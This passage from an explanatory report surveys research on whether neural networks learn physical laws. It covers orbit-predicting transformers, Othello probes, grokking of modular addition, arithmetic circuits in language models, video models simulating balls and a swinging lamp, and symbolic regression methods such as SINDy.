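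The group also trained a transformer on 10 million two-body systems with more similar masses, so that both bodies move noticeably. The results were about as bad, and the recovered formula was m₁/e^r. They also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each one 450 positions of a planet and a number for ten of them, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Ten is enough in principle, because force times r² is constant within one system. Most of the predictions were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have come out since.

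### Othello and a walk along a line

Vafa's group ran the same kind of test on two worlds with a finite number of states. One, which they call a lattice, is a line of two to five positions. A walker steps left or right or stays put, and can't step off either end. The other is the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board. The group used lists of moves to train five kinds of network, including a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that carries a memory from one step to the next. In Othello, the move that each network rated most likely was legal at least 99% of the time, and on a lattice with five positions it was always legal.

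For these worlds, the small datasets gave each state a random yes-or-no label. The probe's first score measures how consistently the network gives the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same state, and its second measures how readily the network gives different answers for different states. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 means no information. On the five-position lattice, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, and the LSTM did best with 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer with random weights and no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. By this measure, training on 20 million games hadn't given the network any bias towards the board.

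Vafa's group found that the networks were better described as grouping boards by their legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling apart different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 when the legal moves differed. All five networks scored lower when the legal moves were the same, both in Othello and on the lattice. When the group fine-tuned a network to reproduce the whole board, the network often got squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the true one.

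The network found a regularity that was sufficient for its task, which makes sense given its training. Training a network to predict the next move rewards it for identifying legal moves, and a transformer has the whole list of earlier moves as input at every turn, so it never has to store a complete board.

The group got a more favourable result when they trained the networks on new questions about the board, such as which colour has more pieces. The transformer that had trained on Othello games answered this question correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the transformer that started from random weights. So the games had taught it something useful about boards. I'd expect a learner that has a law to need very few examples, and the probe tests for this, but a low score doesn't mean that the network has learned nothing about the state.

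### Why the orbit network missed the force

Liu and colleagues traced the failure on orbits to three design choices. The first was the use of 7,000 bins to represent position. A transformer stores a list of numbers for each token, here each bin, and these lists start out random. Bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours in space, but their lists are initially as unrelated as those of bins 3,000 and 12, so the network has to learn the order of the bins from the data.

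To see how well it had done so, Liu's group applied a linear probe to the network that Vafa's group had released. A linear probe multiplies each of a network's internal numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results, to test whether the sum matches some quantity of interest. (Most researchers mean something like this by "probe"; the inductive bias probe is a different kind of test.) The best linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared in the network's internal map as four fuzzy clumps. A network with such a poor map of space can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

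In a simpler world of waves along a line, the quality of the map followed a formula:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Increasing the number of bins (V) tenfold makes the error about 21 times larger, and offsetting that takes about 14 times as many training tokens (D). With 7,000 bins, though, adding data helped less as the dataset approached 100 million tokens. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped much more than adding data.

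Vafa's group had tried giving the network exact coordinates instead of bins and found that it worked less well. Liu's group attributed this to training that did nothing to guard against accumulating error. To generate an orbit, the network takes its own predictions as input, so small mistakes build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Bins limit this buildup by rounding each prediction. Liu's group instead added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, exact coordinates worked better than bins for every size of dataset they tried.

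Even then the network didn't settle on Newton's force. The remaining obstacle was its long context, meaning the number of past positions it could use. Newton's law needs only two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Here Δt is the time between positions. Suppose Δt is 0.2 and a planet circles a sun at distance 1, where the sun's pull causes an acceleration of 1. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was previously at (0.980, −0.199). Without the sun, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull shifts this by 0.2² = 0.04 towards the centre, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

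A linear probe could read the force from the network with an R² of about 0.999 when the context was two positions, but only about 0.9 when it was 100. For the size, shape and direction of the ellipse, the R² was about 0.9 with two positions and about 0.998 with 100. So the short context led to something like Newton's method, and the long context to something like Kepler's.

The ellipse-fitting network predicted more accurately than the network that computes forces. It uses many positions, so noise in any one of them matters less. The force-computing network estimates velocity from only two positions, so a small error in either gives the wrong velocity. Someone who trained both and kept the more accurate one would have discarded the one that computes forces. This is strong evidence against the idea that a network will find the law if it predicts well enough.

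Liu's group describe their constraints as simple and general. These constraints are much weaker than those of Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law with a network that had his laws of motion built in. But Liu's group chose a context of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs two. The simulated suns also all had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. The group only speculate that the force-based network would do better in conditions unlike its training data, which would make its rule a law.

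### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

Vafa's group drew their conclusions from fine-tuned networks. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment, but kept the network's weights fixed and read the force with a linear probe. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for a good part of the 0.91.

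Fine-tuning changed the weights mostly in the network's deeper layers, where it made the planet's speed and distance harder to read but left the masses as readable as before. The group blames the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every sun had the same mass. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's correlation with the true force was about −0.9, as if the sun were pushing the planet away.

Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have learned something it hasn't. None of the networks had learned to predict a simulated supernova explosion well, and linear probes found almost no trace of the explosion's energy in them. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation with the energy to 0.71, apparently because the network learned to predict the energy during the test itself.

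So a bad result after fine-tuning doesn't show that the original network contained no information about the force. But the objection is much weaker evidence that the network had found Newton's law. The complaint about suns of a single mass applies to the test on our own solar system, whereas the five strange formulas came from fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with suns of many masses. The linear probe's correlation also fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its readings for Uranus were off by about 70%. When Internò's group ran symbolic regression on the readings, the best formula was 0.1/r² plus a remainder made of sines. The inverse-square term contained neither mass, although both multiply 1/r² in Newton's law. In the simplest formula on their list, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance.

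A linear probe can find a quantity that the network never uses, which is a problem for Liu's results too. Changing the quantity inside the network and checking whether the output changes to match gives stronger evidence, as researchers have done for arithmetic. In the orbit experiments, the original transformer probably contained a rough trace of the force but couldn't use it on new tasks.

### A network that learned to add on a clock

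The clearest case of a network finding a rule comes from a much smaller problem, modular addition. This is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

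The network soon got every training sum right and nearly all the others wrong, as if it had memorised a table. It stayed that way until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation, called "grokking", in 2022.

Nanda's group worked out how the trained network adds. The sum 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock illustrates the method.

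1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle: 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.
2. Combine the angles with two identities from school trigonometry. The cosine of the total is cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The sine is sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These belong to an angle of 60°, which is 2 o'clock.
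3. Score every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. The highest score wins.

The neighbours score almost as high as the right answer, and with 113 numbers on the circle they would score 0.998. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the network avoids this problem by using several clocks at once, each turning at a different speed. Suppose a second clock moves 150° per hour instead of 30°. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbours, and no wrong answer gets more than 1. The network that Nanda's group studied used five speeds. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

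The group confirmed this by changing the network. When they removed everything from its output except the five speeds, its loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been making its predictions worse. When they instead removed the ten internal directions that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability (4.73). This is much better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the network depends on these quantities.

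The network learned the clock method before its accuracy jumped. For about the first 1,400 passes, it memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, the clock method gradually formed, while accuracy on unseen sums hardly moved. The memorised answers then faded and the accuracy jumped. Weight decay, a common training setting that keeps shrinking all the weights, seems to have caused this shift. A memorised table and the clock method both fit the training sums, but the clock method needs smaller weights. The network never grokked without weight decay or something similar, and there was no delay when it had enough training data.

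The clock method can reasonably be called a law under the definition used here. It is compact, it generates the data, and it works for the 70% of sums that the network never trained on. But the data contain no noise, and the task uses a fixed set of numbers, all of which appeared in training. The network has no symbol for 113 or anything above it, so nobody can test whether its rule extends to larger numbers.

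Later work shows that the method a network learns depends on details of its training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers have found different internal methods for the same sums under different training settings. Transformers with one layer use a handful of speeds, while simpler networks without attention use every speed available, which would be 56 for the numbers up to 112. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the speeds compete within each artificial neuron, and the random starting weights largely decide which one wins. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to represent the clock method doesn't explain why training finds it, and looks for the explanation in the statistics of the training sums.

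Researchers can miss a simple rule inside a network if they describe its activity in the wrong terms. Networks also learn modular multiplication, but earlier analyses found a mess of frequencies and no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the mess came from the analysts' choice of mathematical tool. A tool suited to multiplication showed that the network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. For example, when numbers wrap around at 7, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, they can be multiplied by adding the exponents, which gives 7. The exponents wrap around at 6, so 7 becomes 1, and the answer is 3¹ = 3. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 6 × 4 is 24, which is 3 more than a multiple of 7.

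### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from the same text as everything else. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three mid-sized models on all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

All three models represent numbers in a shape like a coiled spring. The position along the spring gives the number's rough size, and the position around the coil gives a repeating feature such as the last digit. The spring has several coils, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add, the models appear to combine the two numbers' springs into one for the answer, much as the small transformer combined its angles. In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 brings the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 do most of the work of combining them, and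 later layers turn the result into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replacing its internal activity for that number with the activity for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Using only the spring-shaped approximation raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the same activity and 3.09 for a smooth curve. The spring-shaped approximation did worse than the general-purpose summary on three other tasks: dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving a simple equation. So the spring explains addition fairly well but doesn't fully describe how these models represent numbers.

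Nikankin and colleagues had studied the same three models in 2024 and concluded instead that they do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each carried by particular neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) contrasts this view with the idea of a single coherent algorithm. The two accounts may be more similar than they seem, because a neuron that responds to answers ending in 4 looks like a rule of thumb when examined alone but could also be one part of a clock that repeats every ten numbers. GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, which could result from gaps in a collection of rules or from a sound method carried out imprecisely.

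The source of the imprecision is easier to see in larger sums. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 problems of adding three ten-digit numbers. It got 86% of the digits right, and most of the wrong digits were off by one. To find out why, Wen's group separated adding the digits in a column from working out what to carry from the columns to the right.

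In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5, plus a carry from the columns to its right. The tens column adds up to 14, or 1.4 hundreds, and the units column adds up to 11, or 0.11 hundreds, for a total of 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the first digit of the answer is 6. Qwen3-4B seems to use an imprecise version of this total. A small error doesn't change the carry at 1.51, which is far from any whole number, but 1.02 can easily come out as 0.99, making the carry 0 instead of 1.

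Wen's group modelled the blur as random noise with a typical size of 0.05. Their formula predicts a wrong carry about a third of the time for a total of 1.02, and practically never for 1.5. The observed errors fit this pattern fairly well, clustering at totals near whole numbers. The group could also change the digit the model wrote by pushing its internal activity in the direction that represents the carry. Combining their probe's reading of the column sum with the true carry gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the true column sum and the probe's reading of the carry.

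Qwen3-4B adds columns almost perfectly but only estimates the carry, although the exact rule for carrying is simple and its training text surely described it many times. This may be partly because the model writes its answer from the left, so it has to produce the first digit before it has worked out any of the digits that the carry depends on. People who add on paper start from the right, so they have worked out each carry before they need it.

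## Tests of video models on physical motion

Unlike the orbit networks, which received planets' positions as numbers, a video model receives only pixels. It has to infer the objects' positions and speeds before it can apply any law of motion. Most video models are diffusion models. During training, the network gets a real clip mixed with random noise and learns to separate the two. To make a new video, it starts from noise and removes it in steps, usually guided by a first frame or a written description. The loss has no term for physics here either, so any mechanics the network learns must come from the clips.

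### Simulated balls

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of coloured balls, except for a ready-made component that compressed the frames. The videos showed one ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling along a curve. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to determine the speeds, and generated the rest. The group then measured the speeds in the generated videos.

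Larger models and more data reduced the error when the balls' sizes and speeds were within the training range. For a ball at constant speed, the average error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a model 14 times larger with 3 million. There was little room for further improvement, because the measuring method gave an error of 0.010 even on the true videos. But when the sizes and speeds were outside the training range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as big. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. For a mid-sized model, it fell from 0.433 to 0.328 and then rose to 0.358 as the dataset grew a hundredfold.

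Scale also helped with new combinations of familiar things. In a second simulator, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which gives 70 possible combinations. When a model was trained on six combinations, human judges called 67% of its videos of unseen combinations physically implausible. For a model trained on 60 combinations, the rate was 10%. The larger training set also had ten times as many videos, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

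Kang's group tested what the models were doing instead of applying a law. It trained one model only on clips of fast balls, some moving left and some right, and then showed it a slow ball moving right. In the video the model generated, the ball sometimes reversed direction. The group suggests that the model may have copied the clips of balls moving left because it treated them as the closest match for the slow ball. The group's other tests also suggest that the models imitate their training clips.

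In one of these, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square straight after the opening frames, and it turned red squares into red balls. This happened in all 1,400 tests, so colour took priority over shape. Comparing other pairs of features showed that the model prioritised colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. This is a poor ranking for mechanics, since colour has no effect on how a ball moves.

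The models did better on cases that fell between their training examples than on cases outside them. When Kang's group left a wide band of speeds out of the training data, balls that should have moved at those speeds drifted towards the speeds on either side. When the gap was narrower, the model got most of the missing speeds right. In collisions, too, errors were small for unseen speeds surrounded by training speeds and large for speeds outside the training range.

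Changing the model's design helped where adding data hadn't. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, used Kang's simulator for five kinds of motion and found the same weakness in a standard diffusion model, whose average position error rose from 0.069 inside the training range to 0.369 outside it. For their own model, the errors were 0.044 and 0.057. Their model measures the velocity and acceleration of image features in the three opening frames. The network predicts only how the acceleration changes, and fixed arithmetic calculates the rest of the motion. For a ball at constant speed, the right change is zero, so a network that outputs zero is correct at every speed. Much of this result is therefore due to the people who built in the arithmetic.

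### A lamp in an earthquake

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, got far better results without building in any mechanics. They started from six video models already trained on other video, including Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and SANA-Video 2.0. Their scene shows a lamp hanging by a rigid rod from a ceiling that shakes sideways as if in an earthquake. The 5,206 training clips combine 91 earthquake records with 15 simulated buildings.

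Each model receives the first frame, the ceiling's motion and two numbers describing the lamp's length, and has to supply the lamp's motion over 12 seconds. The group left the original weights alone and trained a small set of added ones with the usual loss. (Other researchers do put physics into the training. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, reward a model explicitly for Newtonian motion.)

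Before this training, none of the six models could make the lamp swing normally. The group then tested them on 400 unseen cases with new earthquakes, new buildings, longer and shorter rods, or other hanging objects such as a birdcage. Wan, the most accurate model, had a typical sideways error of 18.7 mm, less than the width of one pixel. When the group halved, switched or stopped the shaking midway through a clip, Wan accurately followed 60 of the 63 changes.

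A small error doesn't show that a model has learned the law, because most of the swings were small and a crude rule works well for them. So Li's group split the motion into three tiers, each a finer correction than the one before.

The first tier is resonance, in which a lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural frequency. If the lamp is treated as a small weight on a light rod, without friction, it moves 1/|1 − Ω²| times as far as the ceiling, where Ω is the shaking frequency divided by the lamp's natural frequency. It moves 1.33 times as far as the ceiling when shaken at half its natural frequency, and a third as far when shaken at twice that frequency. Near Ω = 1, the swing builds up until friction limits it. At resonance, all six models came within about 6% of the right response.

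The second tier tests whether the lamp follows an arc. A rigid rod forces the lamp to rise as it swings out, by about x²/2D, where x is the sideways displacement and D is the rod's length. With a one-metre rod, a 10-degree swing lifts the lamp 1.5 cm, which is less than a pixel, and a 30-degree swing lifts it 13 cm. The ceiling moves only sideways, so no input specifies this rise. Five models kept the lamp close to the arc, but SANA didn't.

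The third tier is the lengthening of the period, the time that one full swing takes. Gravity pulls the lamp back in proportion to the sine of its angle, which grows more slowly than the angle itself, so wide swings take longer:

T = Tn(1 + a²/16 + …)

Here Tn is the period of a very small swing and a is the release angle in radians. Increasing the release angle from 10 to 60 degrees lengthens the period by 6.7% using only the terms shown, or 7.1% with the remaining terms included. For a one-metre lamp with a period of about two seconds, that is 0.14 seconds, or between three and four frames of video.

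The table gives the size of each effect in the training clips, as a share of the squared displacement of the swing.

| Tier | What the lamp must do | Size in training | Models that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Swing most when the shaking matches its own frequency | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | Stay on the arc set by the rod | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | Take longer over wide swings | 0.74% | 5 of 6 after two seconds of motion, 1 of 6 from a single frame |

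To test the third tier, the group kept the ceiling still and released the lamp at various angles. A model passed if its period was closer to the true one than to that of an idealised pendulum, whose period is the same at every angle. This standard is fairly loose, since the typical lengthening of the period in the five models that passed ranged from 0.60 to 1.32 times the correct amount. At 60 degrees, a ratio of 0.60 would mean that the period lengthened by 4.3% instead of 7.1%.

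The models first saw two seconds of motion, roughly one full swing, so they might have copied its period. Li and colleagues checked this by replacing those two seconds with motion from the idealised pendulum, ending in the same frame. Copying would have removed the lengthening of the period, but the lengthening shrank by only 0.02 to 0.20 of the correct amount. The models had picked up an effect that made up less than 1% of the motion in their training clips.

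### Knowing the law, finding the state and carrying it forward

From a single frame, only Wan made wider swings take longer, and only for three of the four random seeds, which set the noise that a video starts from. Hunyuan's lamp, released at 60 degrees, didn't move. When Hunyuan instead started from two seconds of video of a swing that ended in the same pose, the lamp swung, and wider swings correctly took longer. The weights were the same in both tests, so the motionless lamp didn't mean that the model lacked the law.

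To predict a pendulum's motion, a model needs the lamp's state, meaning its position and velocity, but a single frame shows only the position. The model has to assume that the lamp is at rest, in a pose from which it never started during training. At 10 and 20 degrees, close to the usual starting pose, all six models made the lamp swing almost every time.

A model also needs the lamp's length, which sets the period. When the group gave the models incorrect numbers for the length, the lamps still swung at periods that matched the lengths in the picture. When a scene had two or three objects but only one set of numbers, Wan, Hunyuan and a third model, Helios, gave each object roughly its own period.

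This relation between length and period held slightly outside the training range. The training lamps were 0.81 to 1.51 metres long, and the group tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. Wan's typical error in length was at most 6.3%, whereas copying the nearest training lamp would have given an error of at least 14%. So Wan wasn't simply copying its nearest example, which Kang's models seemed to do.

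Even a model with the right law and starting state can later lose track of the motion. These models generate two seconds of video at a time, basing each new stretch only on the previous two seconds of frames. As with the generated orbits, small errors add up. When the group replaced those earlier frames with true ones, the sideways error fell by 61–76%. Replacing them with a still frame, which shows position but no motion, made the error about ten times larger.

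When the group changed how the stretches overlapped, keeping fewer new frames from each before starting another, the swings in Wan's videos died away up to twice as fast, although friction in the scene had not increased. Numerical simulations can behave like this when their time step changes.

A model can produce a bad video because it has the wrong law, misjudged the starting state, or failed to carry the state forward. Giving the model more history helps it judge the starting state, and giving it the true picture at each step reduces errors in carrying the state forward.

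Neither fixed a failure that appeared in a further test, in which Wan also learned to simulate a block rocking on the floor. A real block loses speed each time it hits the floor, but the generated block lost at most 31% of the correct amount. The component that compresses the frames preserved the impacts, so the information was available. Li and colleagues suggest that the impacts may be too brief to provide much training signal, whereas the lengthening of the period affects every swing.

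Using true pictures reduced the error in the block's position but didn't correct its impacts. In another test, removing some of the added weights made the lamp's error 4.5 times larger, yet it still passed all three tiers. As with the orbit networks, accuracy was a poor indicator of which rule the model followed.

### Several laws at once, and real footage

The lamp is one simple system, and the models had thousands of clips of it to learn from. *Apple-π* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models without adapting them. Five were video models, and six combined image understanding with image generation. The 400 test cases, 243 simulated and 157 real, cover falling, sliding, collisions and other basic mechanics. Labels on the first frame give the masses, angles and speeds.

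Each model has to reproduce the labels and pick out the objects (perception), choose the right formula and show the scene at a given moment (formulation), and generate the whole motion (deduction). Scores run from 0 to 1. The best video model, Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.473 overall and 0.315 on deduction. GPT Image 2, which produced a series of still images instead of a video, averaged 0.704 overall but only 0.406 on deduction.

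Comparisons within one model are more informative than these scores on their own, because the scores also depend on things other than correct physics. One task requires the video to end on a white page with a formula written on it. Wan2.2 scored 0.009 on that task, which is weak evidence of how well it shows a ball moving. Even in the deduction score, 40% of the weight goes to things like image quality and clean removal of the labels.

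Most models did worse when a scene combined several laws, as when an object slides down a ramp and then flies off the end. Seedance scored between 0.450 and 0.510 on the three groups of single-law scenes and 0.389 on the combined ones. The flight starts with the object's speed and direction at the end of the ramp, so an error in either makes the flight wrong too, even if the model can handle ramps and flights separately. Some failures began with misreading the starting conditions. In one example, the model kept the labels and tracked the object but misread the arrow showing its initial velocity, so it sent the object the wrong way.

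Real footage was harder than simulation. Wan2.2's score fell from 0.310 to 0.224, and Seedance's from 0.487 to 0.459. The physical laws are the same in both, so Yao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to trouble recognising and tracking objects. Encouragingly, when the adapted Wan from the lamp experiments was given a photograph of a real lamp, it made the lamp swing with the right timing under six new earthquake records.

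An older test on real footage shows a similar gap. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. They shot each one twice and set 100% as the level of agreement between the two takes. The best model at the time scored 29.5%, and models' scores were unrelated to how realistic their videos looked. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues later refined 57.6% of the samples in *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026). The model in *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) scored 45.5% on the corrected test, the highest of 17 models in September 2026. Because the scoring changed, the difference between 29.5% and 45.5% doesn't measure progress exactly.

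### Why the 2024 and 2026 results differ

Unlike Kang's models, which started from scratch, Li's had already trained on other video. To test how much this mattered, Li's group trained two models from scratch on the same lamp clips. On familiar cases, their errors were about half of Wan's, and after two seconds of motion both reproduced the lengthening of the period. But when they started from a single frame of the lamp at a wide angle, it lost its shape, and when the scene contained three lamps, the models merged them into one. They were also much less reliable than Wan at lengths outside the training range. Earlier training therefore wasn't necessary for learning the lengthening, but it helped the models apply what they had learned to unfamiliar scenes.

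Earlier training isn't enough by itself, however. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) asked three older models for videos with different strengths of gravity. With one random seed, the model CogVideoX made an object fall at about 11.4 m/s² whether the request was for 5 or 15, and with another seed at about 7.1. The acceleration changed with the seed but not with the request, so the model wasn't imitating the nearest familiar value either. The scenes were very plain drawings, unlike most of what these models trained on.

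Newer models have the same trouble in more realistic scenes. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including the versions of Wan and Hunyuan used for the lamp. None followed the requested gravity, friction or speed well. When asked for a scene on the Moon, the model that did best on gravity produced a fall at 11.8 m/s², more than seven times the Moon's gravity. After further training on simulated clips, a smaller version of Wan improved even on kinds of interaction that the clips left out. Its typical gravity error on those interactions fell from 140% to a still large 40% to 69%, depending on the version and the prompt.

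The clips used for adaptation probably also matter because each one shows more varied motion. A ball at constant speed shows one velocity per video, while an irregularly shaken lamp passes through many combinations of position and velocity in 12 seconds. This would help explain how models could learn more mechanics from a few thousand lamp clips than from 3 million clips of balls, but nobody has tested it by training the same model on both.

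The tests also differ in how far they go beyond the training data. Kang's group tried speeds well outside the training range, in one experiment as low as 1.0 when the slowest training ball moved at 2.5. The lamp lengths went only about 15% beyond the training range. The test of the period used wide angles that were rare in training: about 1% of the two-second training windows included swings beyond 45 degrees. Kang's models might have looked better too if they had been tested only this mildly beyond their training data.

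The two groups mean different things by learning a law. Kang and colleagues expect a model that has learned a law to make reasonable predictions under any circumstances. Li and colleagues count a law as learned when the motion obeys it on unseen cases, whatever form the law takes inside the model. By that standard, five of the six models learned how a pendulum's period depends on its swing. By this report's stricter definition of a law, the best evidence is the relation between length and period, which Li and colleagues tested only slightly outside the training range. Gravity had the same strength in every lamp clip, so these experiments can't show whether any of the models would correctly slow the lamp's swing in the Moon's weaker gravity.

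## Programs and language models that write down equations

To find out which rule the orbit networks and video models followed, researchers had to work backwards from their outputs or internal activity. Other systems produce a formula that anyone can read and test under conditions far from those in the data. This makes it much easier to check whether the system has found a law. But a formula can also describe a regularity that isn't a law, and the people who built the system may have supplied much of the answer.

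### Finding the equation of a damped spring

Suppose a camera records the position x of a weight on a spring as it slowly comes to rest. The weight's acceleration a depends on x and on its velocity v:

a = −1.01x − 0.2v

The first term is the pull of the spring and the second is friction. A program given only the positions can recover this equation by sparse regression. The best-known method of this kind is SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics), which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced in 2016.

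1. Estimate the velocity and acceleration from the positions. If the positions at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 seconds are 0.5681, 0.4889 and 0.4063, the velocity at 1.0 seconds is about (0.4063 − 0.5681) / 0.2 = −0.81. The acceleration is about (0.4063 − 2 × 0.4889 + 0.5681) / 0.1² = −0.34.
2. List terms that might appear in the equation, such as 1, x, v, x², xv, v², x³, x²v, xv² and v³.
3. Find the ten coefficients that make the sum of these terms match the acceleration as closely as possible over the whole recording. Since the estimates aren't perfect, every term gets some coefficient, perhaps −0.98 for x, −0.21 for v and 0.02 for x².
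4. Set every coefficient smaller than some threshold, say 0.05, to zero. Fit the remaining terms again, and repeat until no more terms drop out.

Only the x and v terms remain, with coefficients close to −1.01 and −0.2. The first step, estimating the acceleration, is sensitive to rounding. If the camera recorded three decimal places instead of four, the estimate would be −0.4, while the true value is −0.33.

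SINDy can only combine terms on its list. If friction depended on the square root of the speed and that term wasn't on the list, more data would improve the fit but never produce the law. This follows from Sterkenburg and Grünwald's argument about sets of candidate rules.

More generally, symbolic regression builds formulas from variables, constants and operations. A common method imitates evolution. The program starts with random formulas, scores each for accuracy and shortness, discards the worst, and makes new ones by changing or swapping parts of the rest. For the spring, a = −x would score well early on, and adding a multiple of v would improve it. This method can find terms that nobody thought to list, but the search is much bigger. With x, v, an adjustable constant and the four operations of arithmetic, there are 25,920 ways to write a formula with four variables and constants (counting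 repeats), like the one for the spring, and about 75 trillion ways to write one with ten.

*Identifying Physical Law of Hamiltonian Systems via Meta-Learning* (2021) points out that both methods assume the unknown law is a combination of known mathematical terms. Someone also has to choose the variables.

Even a perfect search can't distinguish between equations that fit the data equally well. Suppose the spring has no friction and a = −x exactly, and someone releases the weight from x = 1. Then x² + v² always equals 1, so the equation a = −x(x² + v²) gives the same acceleration as a = −x at every moment. A second release, from x = 2, would tell them apart, because a = −x predicts an initial acceleration of −2 and a = −x(x² + v²) predicts −8.

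In *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes which operations to allow, symbolic regression fits several equations, and the program runs the experiment for which the equations' predictions differ most. On two collections with 122 systems in all, LLM-ACES found the right form for up to 70.8% and 69.5% of the equations, respectively. The figures for SINDy, which couldn't choose its data, were 20.1% and 10.2%. The language models were GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B, which are weak by the standards of late 2026.

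### What people had built in

Schmidt and Lipson (2009) made symbolic regression famous with *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*. Their program used motion-tracking data from oscillators and double pendulums to find formulas for energy and other mechanical quantities. They said the program had no prior knowledge of physics.

A program that looks for quantities that stay constant has to exclude trivial answers such as the number 7, which is constant whatever the data. Schmidt and Lipson therefore scored each formula by comparing how pairs of measurements changed relative to each other with what the formula implied. For the frictionless spring, constant energy (½x² + ½v²) implies that a small change in x comes with a change in v that is −x/v times as large, which the program can check against the recording. The number 7 is excluded because it implies no relation between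 x and v that could be checked.

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, argued that the score itself encoded physics: depending on the case, either a consequence of Hamilton's equations, which derive a system's motion from its energy, or Newton's second law for a certain kind of force. *Science*, which had published the original article, rejected their comment. If they are right, the score already specified the form of a law of mechanics, and the search only had to find the law that fitted each pendulum.

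Lemos and colleagues (2022), who were open about their assumptions, trained a neural network on 30 years of data about the real motions of the Sun, the planets and the major moons, without giving it the masses or the gravitational constant. They then used symbolic regression to turn the forces it had learned into a formula, and got Newton's law of gravity.

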